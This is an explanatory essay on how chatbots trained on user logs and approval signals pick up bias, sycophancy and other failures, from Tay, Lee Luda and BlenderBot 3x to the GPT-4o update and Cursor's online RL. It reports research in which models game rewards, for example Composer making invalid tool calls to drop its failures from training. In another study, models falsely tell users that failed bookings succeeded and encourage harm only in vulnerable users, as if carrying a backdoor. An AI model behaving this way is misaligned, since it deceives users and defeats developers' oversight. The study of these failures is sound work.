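Microsoft gave two explanations. It first blamed learning, in a statement reproduced in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016): "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." A day later, Peter Lee, the company's head of research, wrote in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (Microsoft, 2016) that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability and that Microsoft had made a "critical oversight". *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) pointed out that Lee did not say what the oversight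 was.

Accounts differ on which filters Tay had. Ingram wrote that Microsoft apparently had none for specific terms such as racist labels, while sources at the company told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some for vulgarity.

Later accounts go further than this evidence supports. The *Case Studies Page* of a catalogue of attacks on machine learning states that Tay trained on its Twitter conversations and that users poisoned this data, but the page cites Lee's post, which does not describe any training method. Tay could have failed in much the same way with its weights frozen. Microsoft never disclosed whether the weights changed during those hours, how Tay chose its replies, or whether "repeat after me" was a built-in command or something Tay had learned.

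Microsoft's Chinese chatbot, XiaoIce, had about 40 million users and caused no scandal like Tay's. Vanian attributes this to the heavily censored internet from which XiaoIce learned. If he is right, two similar systems learned different manners because they learned from different publics. Microsoft had tested Tay with varied groups of users before the launch, but it had not prepared for the users Tay attracted.

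### Lee Luda

Regulators found out much more about Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Its maker, ScatterLab, released it in December 2020, and it attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month. By early January, users were complaining about its racist, homophobic and ableist replies.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that ScatterLab had trained Luda on about 9.4 billion private messages from 600,000 people, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*. ScatterLab collected the messages from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service, through two of its other apps. One, Science of Love, analysed people's chats to estimate how much a partner liked them.

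ScatterLab trained its algorithms on all of these messages, and it put 100 million of them, written by women in their twenties, into a database from which Luda selected its replies. An offensive reply could therefore be an exact copy of a message a real woman had sent to a friend.

ScatterLab said that Luda's abusive language came from the original messages, not from users after the launch. That makes Luda a clearer case of bias absorption than Tay, because the people who wrote the messages did not know a chatbot would learn from them and so were not trying to corrupt it. The messages suited the purpose unusually well because they showed how young Koreans talk to people they trust. But people are often less careful in private, and the messages contained prejudices and home addresses as well as the warmth ScatterLab wanted.

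ScatterLab trained Luda on conversations between people rather than a chatbot's own logs, but the legal questions are similar. The commission fined the company 103.3 million won (about $92,900) in April 2021. It found that a clause about "new service development" in the apps' terms did not amount to explicit consent. In June 2025, a Seoul court awarded the plaintiffs in a class action up to 400,000 won each. The court rejected the company's arguments that the data was sufficiently pseudonymised and that the training counted as scientific research, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. ScatterLab appealed, according to Lee's July 2025 article *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*.

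### What BlenderBot 3x measured

Neither company published an experiment that compared its chatbot with and without the users' text. Meta published one for BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot that Shuster and colleagues released in August 2022. Xu and colleagues studied the 227,637 conversations, containing more than 5 million messages, that it had with adults in the United States in its first three and a half months. They then trained a successor, BlenderBot 3x, on these conversations.

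The researchers first classified a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. By this rule, which they admit is rather arbitrary, about 30% of participants had tested the bot's limits or sent it abuse. They then had three paid raters judge each message in a sample of about 13,000, and took the majority verdict.

| Messages that raters judged good | All conversations | Standard | Adversarial |
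|---|---|---|---|
| Written by users | 66.3% | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| Written by the model | 83.1% | 85.5% | 77.2% |

The raters found 10.3% of the users' messages inappropriate, compared with 1.1% of the model's. They also marked down 10.7% of user messages for ignoring what the bot had just written. It is fair to fault a conversation partner for this, but a person who abruptly changes the subject with a chatbot has done nothing wrong. The ratings are better evidence that user messages make poor examples for a chatbot than that the users behaved badly.

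Xu and colleagues used a small version of the model, with 3 billion weights, to compare ways of training on the log. For each result, they used a reward model to estimate the share of replies that people would call good. They also measured the word overlap, on a scale of 0 to 100, between the replies and answers from members of the research lab.

| Training data for the 3-billion-weight model | Reward-model score | Word overlap |
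|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot 3 data | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| The same plus public dialogue datasets | 82.9% | 16.29 |
| Both plus all user turns | 79.0% | 15.27 |
| Both plus all model turns | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Both plus model turns that the reward model labelled good or bad | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same after a second round | 94.5% | 17.76 |

Adding all the user turns made the model worse on both measures. Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons: many of the messages were poor or toxic, and the tests concerned the bot's turns, not the users'. They did not train a model with only the good user turns added, so the experiment can't separate these reasons. Adding all the model turns helped slightly. Ulmer and colleagues found a similarly modest effect when they trained an agent on its own unfiltered dialogues.

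The large gain came from using the reward model to label each of the bot's old replies as good or bad. The new model learned to imitate the good replies, and a method called Cringe loss taught it to avoid the bad ones. For each token of a bad reply, this method picks another token to which the model gives a high probability and trains the model to rank it above the original token.

The 90.4% is not a fully independent measure, since the same reward model chose the training examples and scored the result. A chatbot that had merely learned the reward model's quirks would also have scored higher. The reward model was right 87.5% of the time when tested only on messages where all three raters agreed. Word overlap is a cruder but more independent check, and it rose much less. In the second round, the reward-model score gained another 4.1 points, while the overlap rose by only 0.28.

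Labelling also did little to make replies safer in hostile conversations. In the most adversarial ones, 64.2% of the original small model's replies were safe, compared with 59.8% after training on the labelled replies. One likely reason is that some of the replies labelled good were unsafe.

Xu and colleagues had much more success by training the model to answer hostile messages with a polite change of subject. When they used a single stock sentence for this, the model became almost perfectly safe but used the sentence far too often, and its reward-model score fell to 39.7%. They then varied the sentence and added examples that discouraged it in harmless conversations. This version gave safe replies 99.6% of the time in the most adversarial conversations, and its score returned to 90.4%.

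For the full model, with 175 billion weights, the researchers relied on people instead of the reward model. They also discarded approved replies from conversations with users who had written unsafe messages. Raters judged 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's replies good, and this rose to 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after one, two and three rounds of training on the log. The test covered 213 conversations, all with harmless openings, so the results show improvement in ordinary conversation but do not measure resistance to abuse. Members of the public gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of BlenderBot 3x's messages and 2.12% of the older model's, but they also marked slightly more of BlenderBot 3x's messages as nonsensical.

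Chatbots have improved a lot since 2022, but BlenderBot 3x remains an unusually complete public account of a deployed chatbot's conversation log and the effects of training on it. The share of hostile users in that log will not carry over to other services. Conversations were much less adversarial in a small trial that recruited people through advertisements before the press had covered the bot. After the launch, many people wanted to talk about Meta and its chief executive.

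### How a busy minority can shift a model

A developer could remove every abusive message and still have an unrepresentative log, because some people write far more than others. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose 100 users write 1,800 messages about a disputed question. Ten of them write 90 messages each, half of the total, and the other 90 write ten each. Nine of the ten busy users hold a certain view, as do 45 of the others. So 54 of the 100 users hold the view, but it appears in 810 + 450 = 1,260 messages, or 70%.

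Imitation training aims for the share of messages. If 70% of the messages express the view, the loss is lowest when the model expresses it with a probability of 0.70. Call the model's current probability *b* and the share in the users' text *u*, and suppose that each update closes a fraction *λ* of the gap between them:

$$b_{k+1} = b_k + \lambda\,(u - b_k)$$

If a model starts evenly divided (*b*₀ = 0.50), with *u* = 0.70 and *λ* = 0.1, the first update moves *b* to 0.52, a change few tests would detect. After ten updates *b* is 0.63, and it keeps rising towards 0.70, although no single update looks like a decision to take sides.

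Now let the developer mix anchor data, which reflects the original balance, into every update. If *α* is the strength of its pull, the rule becomes

$$b_{k+1} = b_k + \lambda\,(u - b_k) + \alpha\,(b_0 - b_k)$$

The model stops moving when the two pulls cancel, which happens at

$$b^{*} = \frac{\alpha b_0 + \lambda u}{\alpha + \lambda}$$

With *α* = 0.3, *b* settles at 0.55, so the model still closes a quarter of the gap even when the anchor is three times as strong as the users' text. If the developer instead gave every user equal weight, *u* would be 0.54, and the model could not drift past that even without an anchor.

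The anchor limits how far the model moves toward what its users say, whether they are right or wrong. Suppose *b* is the probability that the model gives a museum's new opening hours correctly, and every user who mentions the hours gets them right, so *u* = 1. With the same weights, *b* would settle at about 0.63, and the model would still give the wrong hours in more than a third of its answers.

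In real training, the size of each step depends on the amount of data and the training settings, and users may change their views after talking to the model. The example also treats a single view as if the model stored it separately from everything else.

### How opinions spread to other subjects

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that a model's opinions are connected. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* that fine-tuning a model on one political topic also changes its stance on unrelated ones. They looked for the cause among the model's neurons, the small units whose activity produces its output. In each of four models, some neurons affected the stance on a single topic, while others affected stances on many political topics. The researchers then developed a form of fine-tuning that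 inhibits selected neurons, which reduced the spread to other topics.

The general neurons offer a plausible explanation. Training adjusts the weights to make the examples more probable. If a model already has an internal representation of a conservative or a progressive writer, strengthening it makes all of that writer's sentences more probable at once, and also changes the model's answers to questions the examples don't cover.

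Opinions also spread between languages. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) trained two small models towards left-wing or right-wing positions and then questioned them in five languages. Their opinions shifted in all five, with no significant difference between languages on most issues. Almost all the models still leaned left after training, but the right-trained ones did so least. For a global chatbot, a dispute among users in one country could therefore affect answers in languages those users do not speak.

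Training text that looks harmless can also shift a model's political views. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) fine-tuned separate versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced texts about economics, all of them harmless-looking. When asked about Black people, a version trained on the right-leaning texts attributed the remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences instead of discrimination. In answer to a leading question, a related version endorsed a largely genetic explanation of racial differences in IQ. The left-leaning versions showed some openness to political violence. The researchers chose these replies as extreme examples, so they don't show how often such replies occur. A filter that looks for insults or slogans would probably have let all of the training texts through.

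In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers trained one copy of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to prefer coastal American sports teams and another to prefer southern ones. The training data contained no politics. The researchers expected the first copy to become more liberal and the second more conservative. On nine political questions chosen in advance, the copies' answers moved away from the original model's and were occasionally radical, but the researchers could find no clear reason why these datasets had produced these particular changes. A developer who knows what is in a batch of conversations may therefore still be unable to predict which opinions it will change.

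The format of the training data seems to limit the effect. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) trained a model to match how people answer multiple-choice surveys. Training on any one topic brought the model's answers closer to people's on nearly all the others. Its free-form answers did not noticeably change, which the researchers attribute to having trained it only to choose letters. Chat logs are ordinary prose, so training on them lacks this protection.

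These experiments used training data chosen to express particular preferences. A chat log mixes many opinions with many more requests for recipes and code, and opposing views partly cancel out. The experiments show that a lopsided set of opinions can have wide effects, but not how lopsided a typical log is. They also mostly concern what a model learns to write in its own voice. The effect may be weaker if the opinions appear only in turns marked as the user's.

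### When narrow bad data has broad effects

Emergent misalignment is a more worrying form of the same spread, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples begins to behave badly in general. In the best-known example, a model trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The explanation may be similar to the one for political views. A writer who means harm is more likely to produce insecure code, so training on such code may strengthen the model's representation of that kind of writer.

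Chat logs contain many bad examples. Nearly a quarter of the users' messages in BlenderBot 3's adversarial conversations were inappropriate, and an attacker can add more. The small model scored lower after training on all user turns, but those scores do not show whether it also became more hostile or less honest on other subjects.

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) directly examines how training data affects a model's honesty. The researchers mixed different proportions of misaligned examples into Dolly, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, and tested whether the resulting models would misstate facts given in the prompt. They also studied an assistant that learns from conversations with biased users, and concluded that such a model can become deceptive without anyone intending it.

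In that second case, users can pass on their bias without writing anything offensive. They may approve of replies that support what they already believe, or of advice that seems good at first and does harm only later. When the model is trained on those conversations, it learns the users' bias from its own replies, so removing every user turn from the loss would not prevent this.

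## Learning what users approve of

People usually like good replies and dislike bad ones, as developers who train on approval assume, but the exceptions follow patterns. For example, people enjoy agreement, and they thank an assistant for work they cannot check.

### Who reacts, and to what

Few users rate chatbot responses. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It also cites earlier research in which frequent requests for ratings made people less satisfied. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) found that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a Love reaction (a heart).

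Silence tells a developer very little. A user may be satisfied with a reply and still not copy it, as *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out, so a developer who takes copying as a sign of approval can't treat every uncopied reply as a failure. Some kinds of reply also prompt more reactions than others. If only satisfied users click, the share of replies that get a thumbs-up is

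$$P(\text{thumbs-up}) = P(\text{satisfied}) \times P(\text{thumbs-up} \mid \text{satisfied})$$

Suppose a plain, correct answer about tax satisfies 90% of users, and 1% of those satisfied users click thumbs-up. A warmer, vaguer answer satisfies only 60%, but 3% of those users click. The plain answer then gets a thumbs-up 0.9% of the time and the warmer one 1.8%, so a reward model that predicts clicks will score the warmer answer twice as high. Collecting more ratings would make these estimates more precise, but the ranking would still be wrong.

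Han and colleagues found that heart reactions were concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often gave them to end a chat warmly. Messages containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on 1 million messages to predict whether a user would give a message a heart. They oversampled messages with hearts to make up 10% of the examples and counted every message without one as a negative. They then used reinforcement learning to train three versions of a chatbot based on Meta's Llama 3. The versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. All three also received rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3) from reward models trained on expert annotations. Each version then answered at least 1 million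 prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest gain was about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply, even when the user had typed gibberish. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model scores well without doing what the developer wanted.

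Rewarding hearts also conflicted with safety. Users rarely react well to a refusal, even a proper one, so the reward model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to preserve safety.

Hearts were informative. Users who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. The reward model's scores also had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real heart rate across ten versions of the chatbot. But Meta had not trained any of those versions to earn hearts, and a measure can become less reliable once a model learns to raise it.

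A later Meta project relied on users' reactions much more cautiously, although its explicit aim was to keep people engaged. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team took its main reward from trained annotators because user signals remained noisy after extensive filtering. It tried five user signals and kept two for selecting training examples: a thumbs-up, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes.

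Annotators' judgements did not prevent every failure. The reward model for user conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, while the one for internal test conversations did so in only 43.7%. In a week-long trial, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The model had learned to score well on one reward model, apparently in part by using far more emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

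### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The best-documented case in a commercial chatbot is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

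By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. To reduce the harm quickly, the company changed the system prompt that night, which is the set of standing instructions the model reads before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account of 2 May explains that the company usually tests many small changes to its training separately and then combines them in one model. This update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresh data, all of which had looked beneficial on their own. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been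 limiting sycophancy.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Let the total reward be

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{main}} + \alpha\,r_{\text{approval}}$$

where *α* is the weight on user approval. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on approval, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank reply earns more as long as *α* is below 0.4. Now suppose three separate changes each add 0.15 to *α*. Any one or two of them leave the frank reply ahead. With all three, *α* is 0.45, the flattering reply earns more, and training begins to push the model the other way.

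OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard test results generally looked good, and people in a small user trial seemed to like the new model. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off", but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. Trials with users measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that has learned to please users will tend to do well on these measures whether or not its replies are good, so neither the training nor the trial reliably separated good replies from ones that merely pleased users.

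The role of thumbs ratings is still uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It published no comparison with a model trained without the new reward. It also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. It also planned to weight long-term satisfaction much more heavily when using feedback. OpenAI did not say in either statement that it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

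### When only a few users reward bad advice

GPT-4o's flattery was obvious enough that OpenAI noticed it within days. But a model could also learn to behave badly only with the people who reward it for doing so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, another language model decided how those users would rate it, and the researchers trained it on the ratings. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a label of good or bad for each conversation. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving, in four settings:

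- In therapy-like chats, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and approved when they got it.
- In booking chats, the model's booking tool always failed, and users could not see the error.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and rated the chatbot more highly if they tried it and enjoyed it.
- In political chats, users approved of agreement with their opinions.

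When all users gave such feedback, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use and violence, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and left out the drawbacks of risky choices.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by letting most users reward sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and to advise everyone else properly. It could learn different replies because the conversations contained clues about each person, such as signs of dependence on the chatbot. It could therefore please the 2% without losing approval from the other 98%. The average rating would hardly reveal the change, since even a rise in approval from zero to 100% among the 2% would raise the overall figure by only two percentage points. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor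 that nobody planted, with a vulnerable user as the trigger.

They tried two remedies. One was to mix examples of safe behaviour from two public datasets into every round. These examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. One likely reason is that general examples of safe replies do not cover the situations in which users were rewarding other behaviour.

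The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, read the conversations and remove those in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and started talking people out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini often missed this subtler behaviour. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the harmful replies, but the borderline ones it let through were enough to teach the chatbot to behave harmfully.

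Standard tests also missed much of the problem. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and showed no difference when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety data improved the benchmark scores without fixing the behaviour, so a developer could have wrongly concluded that it had worked. When the researchers let one model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

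The experiments used simulated users, and the researchers wrote the vulnerable ones to reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting was unrealistic, but they found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights. They rely on the 2% result to argue that if even a few real users reward harmful replies and the model can identify them, training on approval encourages the model to single them out. Paid annotators can also reward bad replies, but the model usually has no information about the individual annotator and so can't tailor its behaviour to that person.

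Some evidence from real users is consistent with this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, including those that might weaken a person's judgement or control over their decisions. Users were more likely to give these conversations a thumbs-up than conversations in general, and this held across subject areas. But the ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less disempowering reply.

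### Thanks for work that failed

The booking experiment relied on users who approved of a failure because they could not see it. Other users see the failure but are polite about it. Kongsilp, whose self-judging model improved and then declined, studied both problems over 127 simulated runs, the longest lasting a year.

The models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion weights, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Each day, a model attempted 30 tasks and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then decided which attempts were good enough to learn from, and the model trained on them overnight. The training changed only a small set of added weights, called an adapter.

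Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the 0.6B model had to search for and buy products that matched a request. The model's score is its average, from 0 to 100, on 50 tasks it never practised. Before any training it scored 13. Kongsilp compared training under four judges against no training, with five runs of each, though one self-judged run crashed early.

| Who chose the lessons | Average score after 14 days |
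|---|---|
| The shop's true result | 63.2 |
| The simulated user's verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | 27.0 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14.2 |

With true results, the model reached 62 within a week and stayed there. A separate year-long run ended at 61. Self-judging did almost as well at first, averaging 55 after a week, but every run then declined. When the model judged itself after hearing the user, the average across year-long runs peaked at 52 around the sixth day and finished at 5. Adapters designed to protect earlier learning did not prevent the decline.

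Relying on the user's verdict produced uneven results for a different reason. The user never approved a failure, but their verdicts yielded at most seven lessons in two weeks. Three of the five runs still reached 54 to 61, while the other two hardly improved.

A real system has to work out what users mean, so Kongsilp trained a separate small model to interpret their reactions and kept its weights fixed so that the shopping model could not influence its judgments. The first version did fairly well when users said plainly whether a purchase was right. Kongsilp then made the users more lifelike, so that some gave up politely or changed the subject, and introduced a second version.

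Three of the five runs with that reader fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In each, the model had learned from one to three polite thank-yous that the reader wrongly scored as successes. In one case, a user asked for loafers and the model bought nothing. The user thanked it warmly for trying, and the reader gave the attempt the top score. The other two runs reached 55 and 57.

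A few failed examples could do this much damage because the runs had little else to learn from. On the first night, a run with a reader had at most six lessons. Across all three versions of the reader, seven of the 20 runs learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended with scores between 0 and 3. This is stronger evidence than Kongsilp's correlation of −0.81, across 97 runs, between the share of failed lessons and the final score. That correlation is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces little except failures.

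The third reader first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict, and ignored it if not. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the second. Four of its five runs were at 53 to 60 after two weeks, while the fifth collapsed after a single misread thank-you. The other four then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. These runs had only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the runs with true results. Kongsilp does not know whether having so few lessons caused the decline, and proposes testing this by limiting a run with true results to two lessons a day.

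A better reader can't help when the user doesn't know the result. Kongsilp tested this with *τ*²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer never sees. Customers sincerely thanked the agent after it used the wrong payment method or broke a rule. The third reader interpreted their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it chose as lessons were failures.

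Over 30 days, the 1.7B model's success rate in this test fell from 23% to 4%. Misplaced thanks may not explain the whole fall, because the model also dropped from 23% to 13% when it learned only from true successes. About three-quarters of those successes were airline tasks, and the model got worse at the other tasks. With three runs per condition, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The difference is clearer on the airline tasks alone, where the model ended at 35% when it learned from true successes and 2% when it learned from customers' thanks. The 0.6B model did not collapse, probably because it found only about two lessons a day.

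These results have other limitations. In the shop, "collapse" mostly meant that the model stopped buying. The untrained model completed a purchase in 19% of the test tasks, the runs with true results in 99%, and the collapsed runs in 4%. Training did not make the purchases match the requests any better, so the model largely learned to press the buy button. A few bad examples may undo a single habit more easily than they would change a large model with many skills. All the users were simulated. Kongsilp wrote the shop's users, and built the third reader after seeing how the second had failed. Unlike the runs with true results, the other runs could retry failed tasks and received some preference training, so the judge was not the only difference between them.

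### What the user's next message can teach

Users who complain often say what was wrong with a reply, which is much more informative than a thank-you. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this information by comparing how the model originally wrote a reply with how it would have written it after seeing the user's next message.

Take a user who asks for a yes or no and gets a full sentence. The user replies that only yes or no was wanted. The developer gives the model the original question again, with this complaint added as a hint, and calculates how likely it now finds each token of its old reply. Write *x* for the conversation up to the reply, *o* for the user's next message and *y*ᵢ for the reply's *i*-th token. The training signal for that token is

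$$A_i = \log \frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where *y*₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the tokens before it. If the complaint lowers a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.05, *A*ᵢ is about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely next time. If the probability rises, training reinforces the token. If the user changes the subject to a multiplication problem, the probabilities hardly move and the model learns almost nothing. The method therefore ignores many irrelevant messages without a separate filter.

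The researchers tested the method on 14,000 WildChat conversations that contained signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on all five main measures. On AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's replies with those of a reference model, its win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead, the win rate rose to 50.7%, but the score on hard mathematics and coding questions fell from 14.0 to 13.4. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval and lost 1.2 on the hard questions.

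Training models to imitate the replies in the same conversations did far worse. It cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval win rate from 37.9% to 18.9%. Many of the replies came from older models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations, so the useful information was in the users' objections.

The method depends on how the model responds to an objection. Suppose a user wrongly insists that a museum is open on Mondays. If the model would give in after reading this, the comparison favours giving in, and training moves the model towards the user's mistake. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish benign signals from hostile ones, and that users might reward evasive or misleading replies. The method also works quickly, which adds to the concern. After only 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model's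 summaries beat the original model's in over 85% of comparisons. When the user's preferences were reversed, the model soon adapted to the new ones.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, examined how much complaints add to what a model could work out alone. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and asked two models to revise the replies users had complained about, with and without seeing the complaint. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 26% and 53%.

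In a second test, researchers planted errors in good answers to mathematics and programming questions. Messages explaining how to fix the error helped most, but just saying that the answer was wrong still raised the share of successful fixes by 3 to 10 percentage points.

The researchers then had a stronger model choose between the two revisions. For real complaints where only the revision made with the complaint had solved the problem, the stronger model chose that revision in just 34% of cases when Gemini had written it, and in 54% when Qwen had. It seemed to favour changes of style over corrections of substance. Developers who use a model to decide whether user feedback has improved a reply may therefore reject corrections that the model could not have found by itself.

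Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions within a conversation, without updating any weights, though they expect the result to carry over to training. They used a model to judge whether a revision had fixed the problem. Its judgments agreed well with a person's on the planted errors but only weakly on the real complaints, so the figures for real conversations are less certain. Only 48% of the real complaints applied to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it isn't vegan is talking about their own diet, and a model trained on that objection might start giving everyone vegan recipes.

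These findings are compatible with Kongsilp's. A specific complaint contains information the model can learn from, and the user usually has some reason for making it. Users may say thanks because the response worked, because they are polite, or because they don't know whether it worked.

### Training on live use

Some companies already train models on users' reactions in a fast cycle. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has described two such systems. One, the Tab model, suggests the next change to a program as the user types, and the user accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, the company can release a new version and collect the data for the next training step in 1.5 to 2 hours.

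Their simplified example of the reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model gains by speaking up only when that chance is above 25%. The real formula also takes account of the suggestion's size. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplied together, these figures imply that people accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions.

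Approval works unusually well as a reward for code suggestions because users respond to every suggestion shown, are looking at the code when they do, and can reject a suggestion without feeling awkward. But they can still accept code with a hidden error, and this reward would count that as a success.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does longer jobs that involve reading files, running commands and editing programs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the model's weights, checks the result against its tests, and can release a new version every five hours. In a live comparison, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor gives no margins of error for these figures.

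Composer also learned to exploit the reward in two ways. One involved tool calls, which Composer uses for actions such as opening a file. Cursor had been discarding any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, which removed those failures from the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

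Composer exploited the other loophole by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky changes. Part of its reward depended on the quality of its edits, so it could not be penalized for code it did not write. Tab is deliberately not penalized for withholding a suggestion, but a user who gives an agent a job expects it to do the work. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward. Otherwise, the share of replies with edits would have fallen sharply.

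The Composer report by Jackson and co-authors argues that cheating is harder to hide from real users than in a simulated test, because people trying to get work done will object. That is plausible when the cheating gets in their way. But a clarifying question often looks considerate, and each user sees only a few. The change was easier to detect in the overall rate of edits than in any single conversation.

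Cursor expects its agents to work for hours before they return to the user. Feedback will then be rarer, but Jackson and his co-authors think it will be clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Longer jobs also give the user more work to check, and a reward based on the user's judgement won't account for anything the user overlooks.

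## When the model changes the users it learns from

In the earlier example of ten busy users, the model moved towards its users' views without changing them. Suppose instead that a chatbot tells gardeners that coffee grounds keep slugs away, and many of them believe it. Weeks later, one of them asks how thickly to spread the grounds, "since they keep slugs off". A thousand such messages look like a thousand gardeners reporting their own experience, although they all come from one claim the model made.

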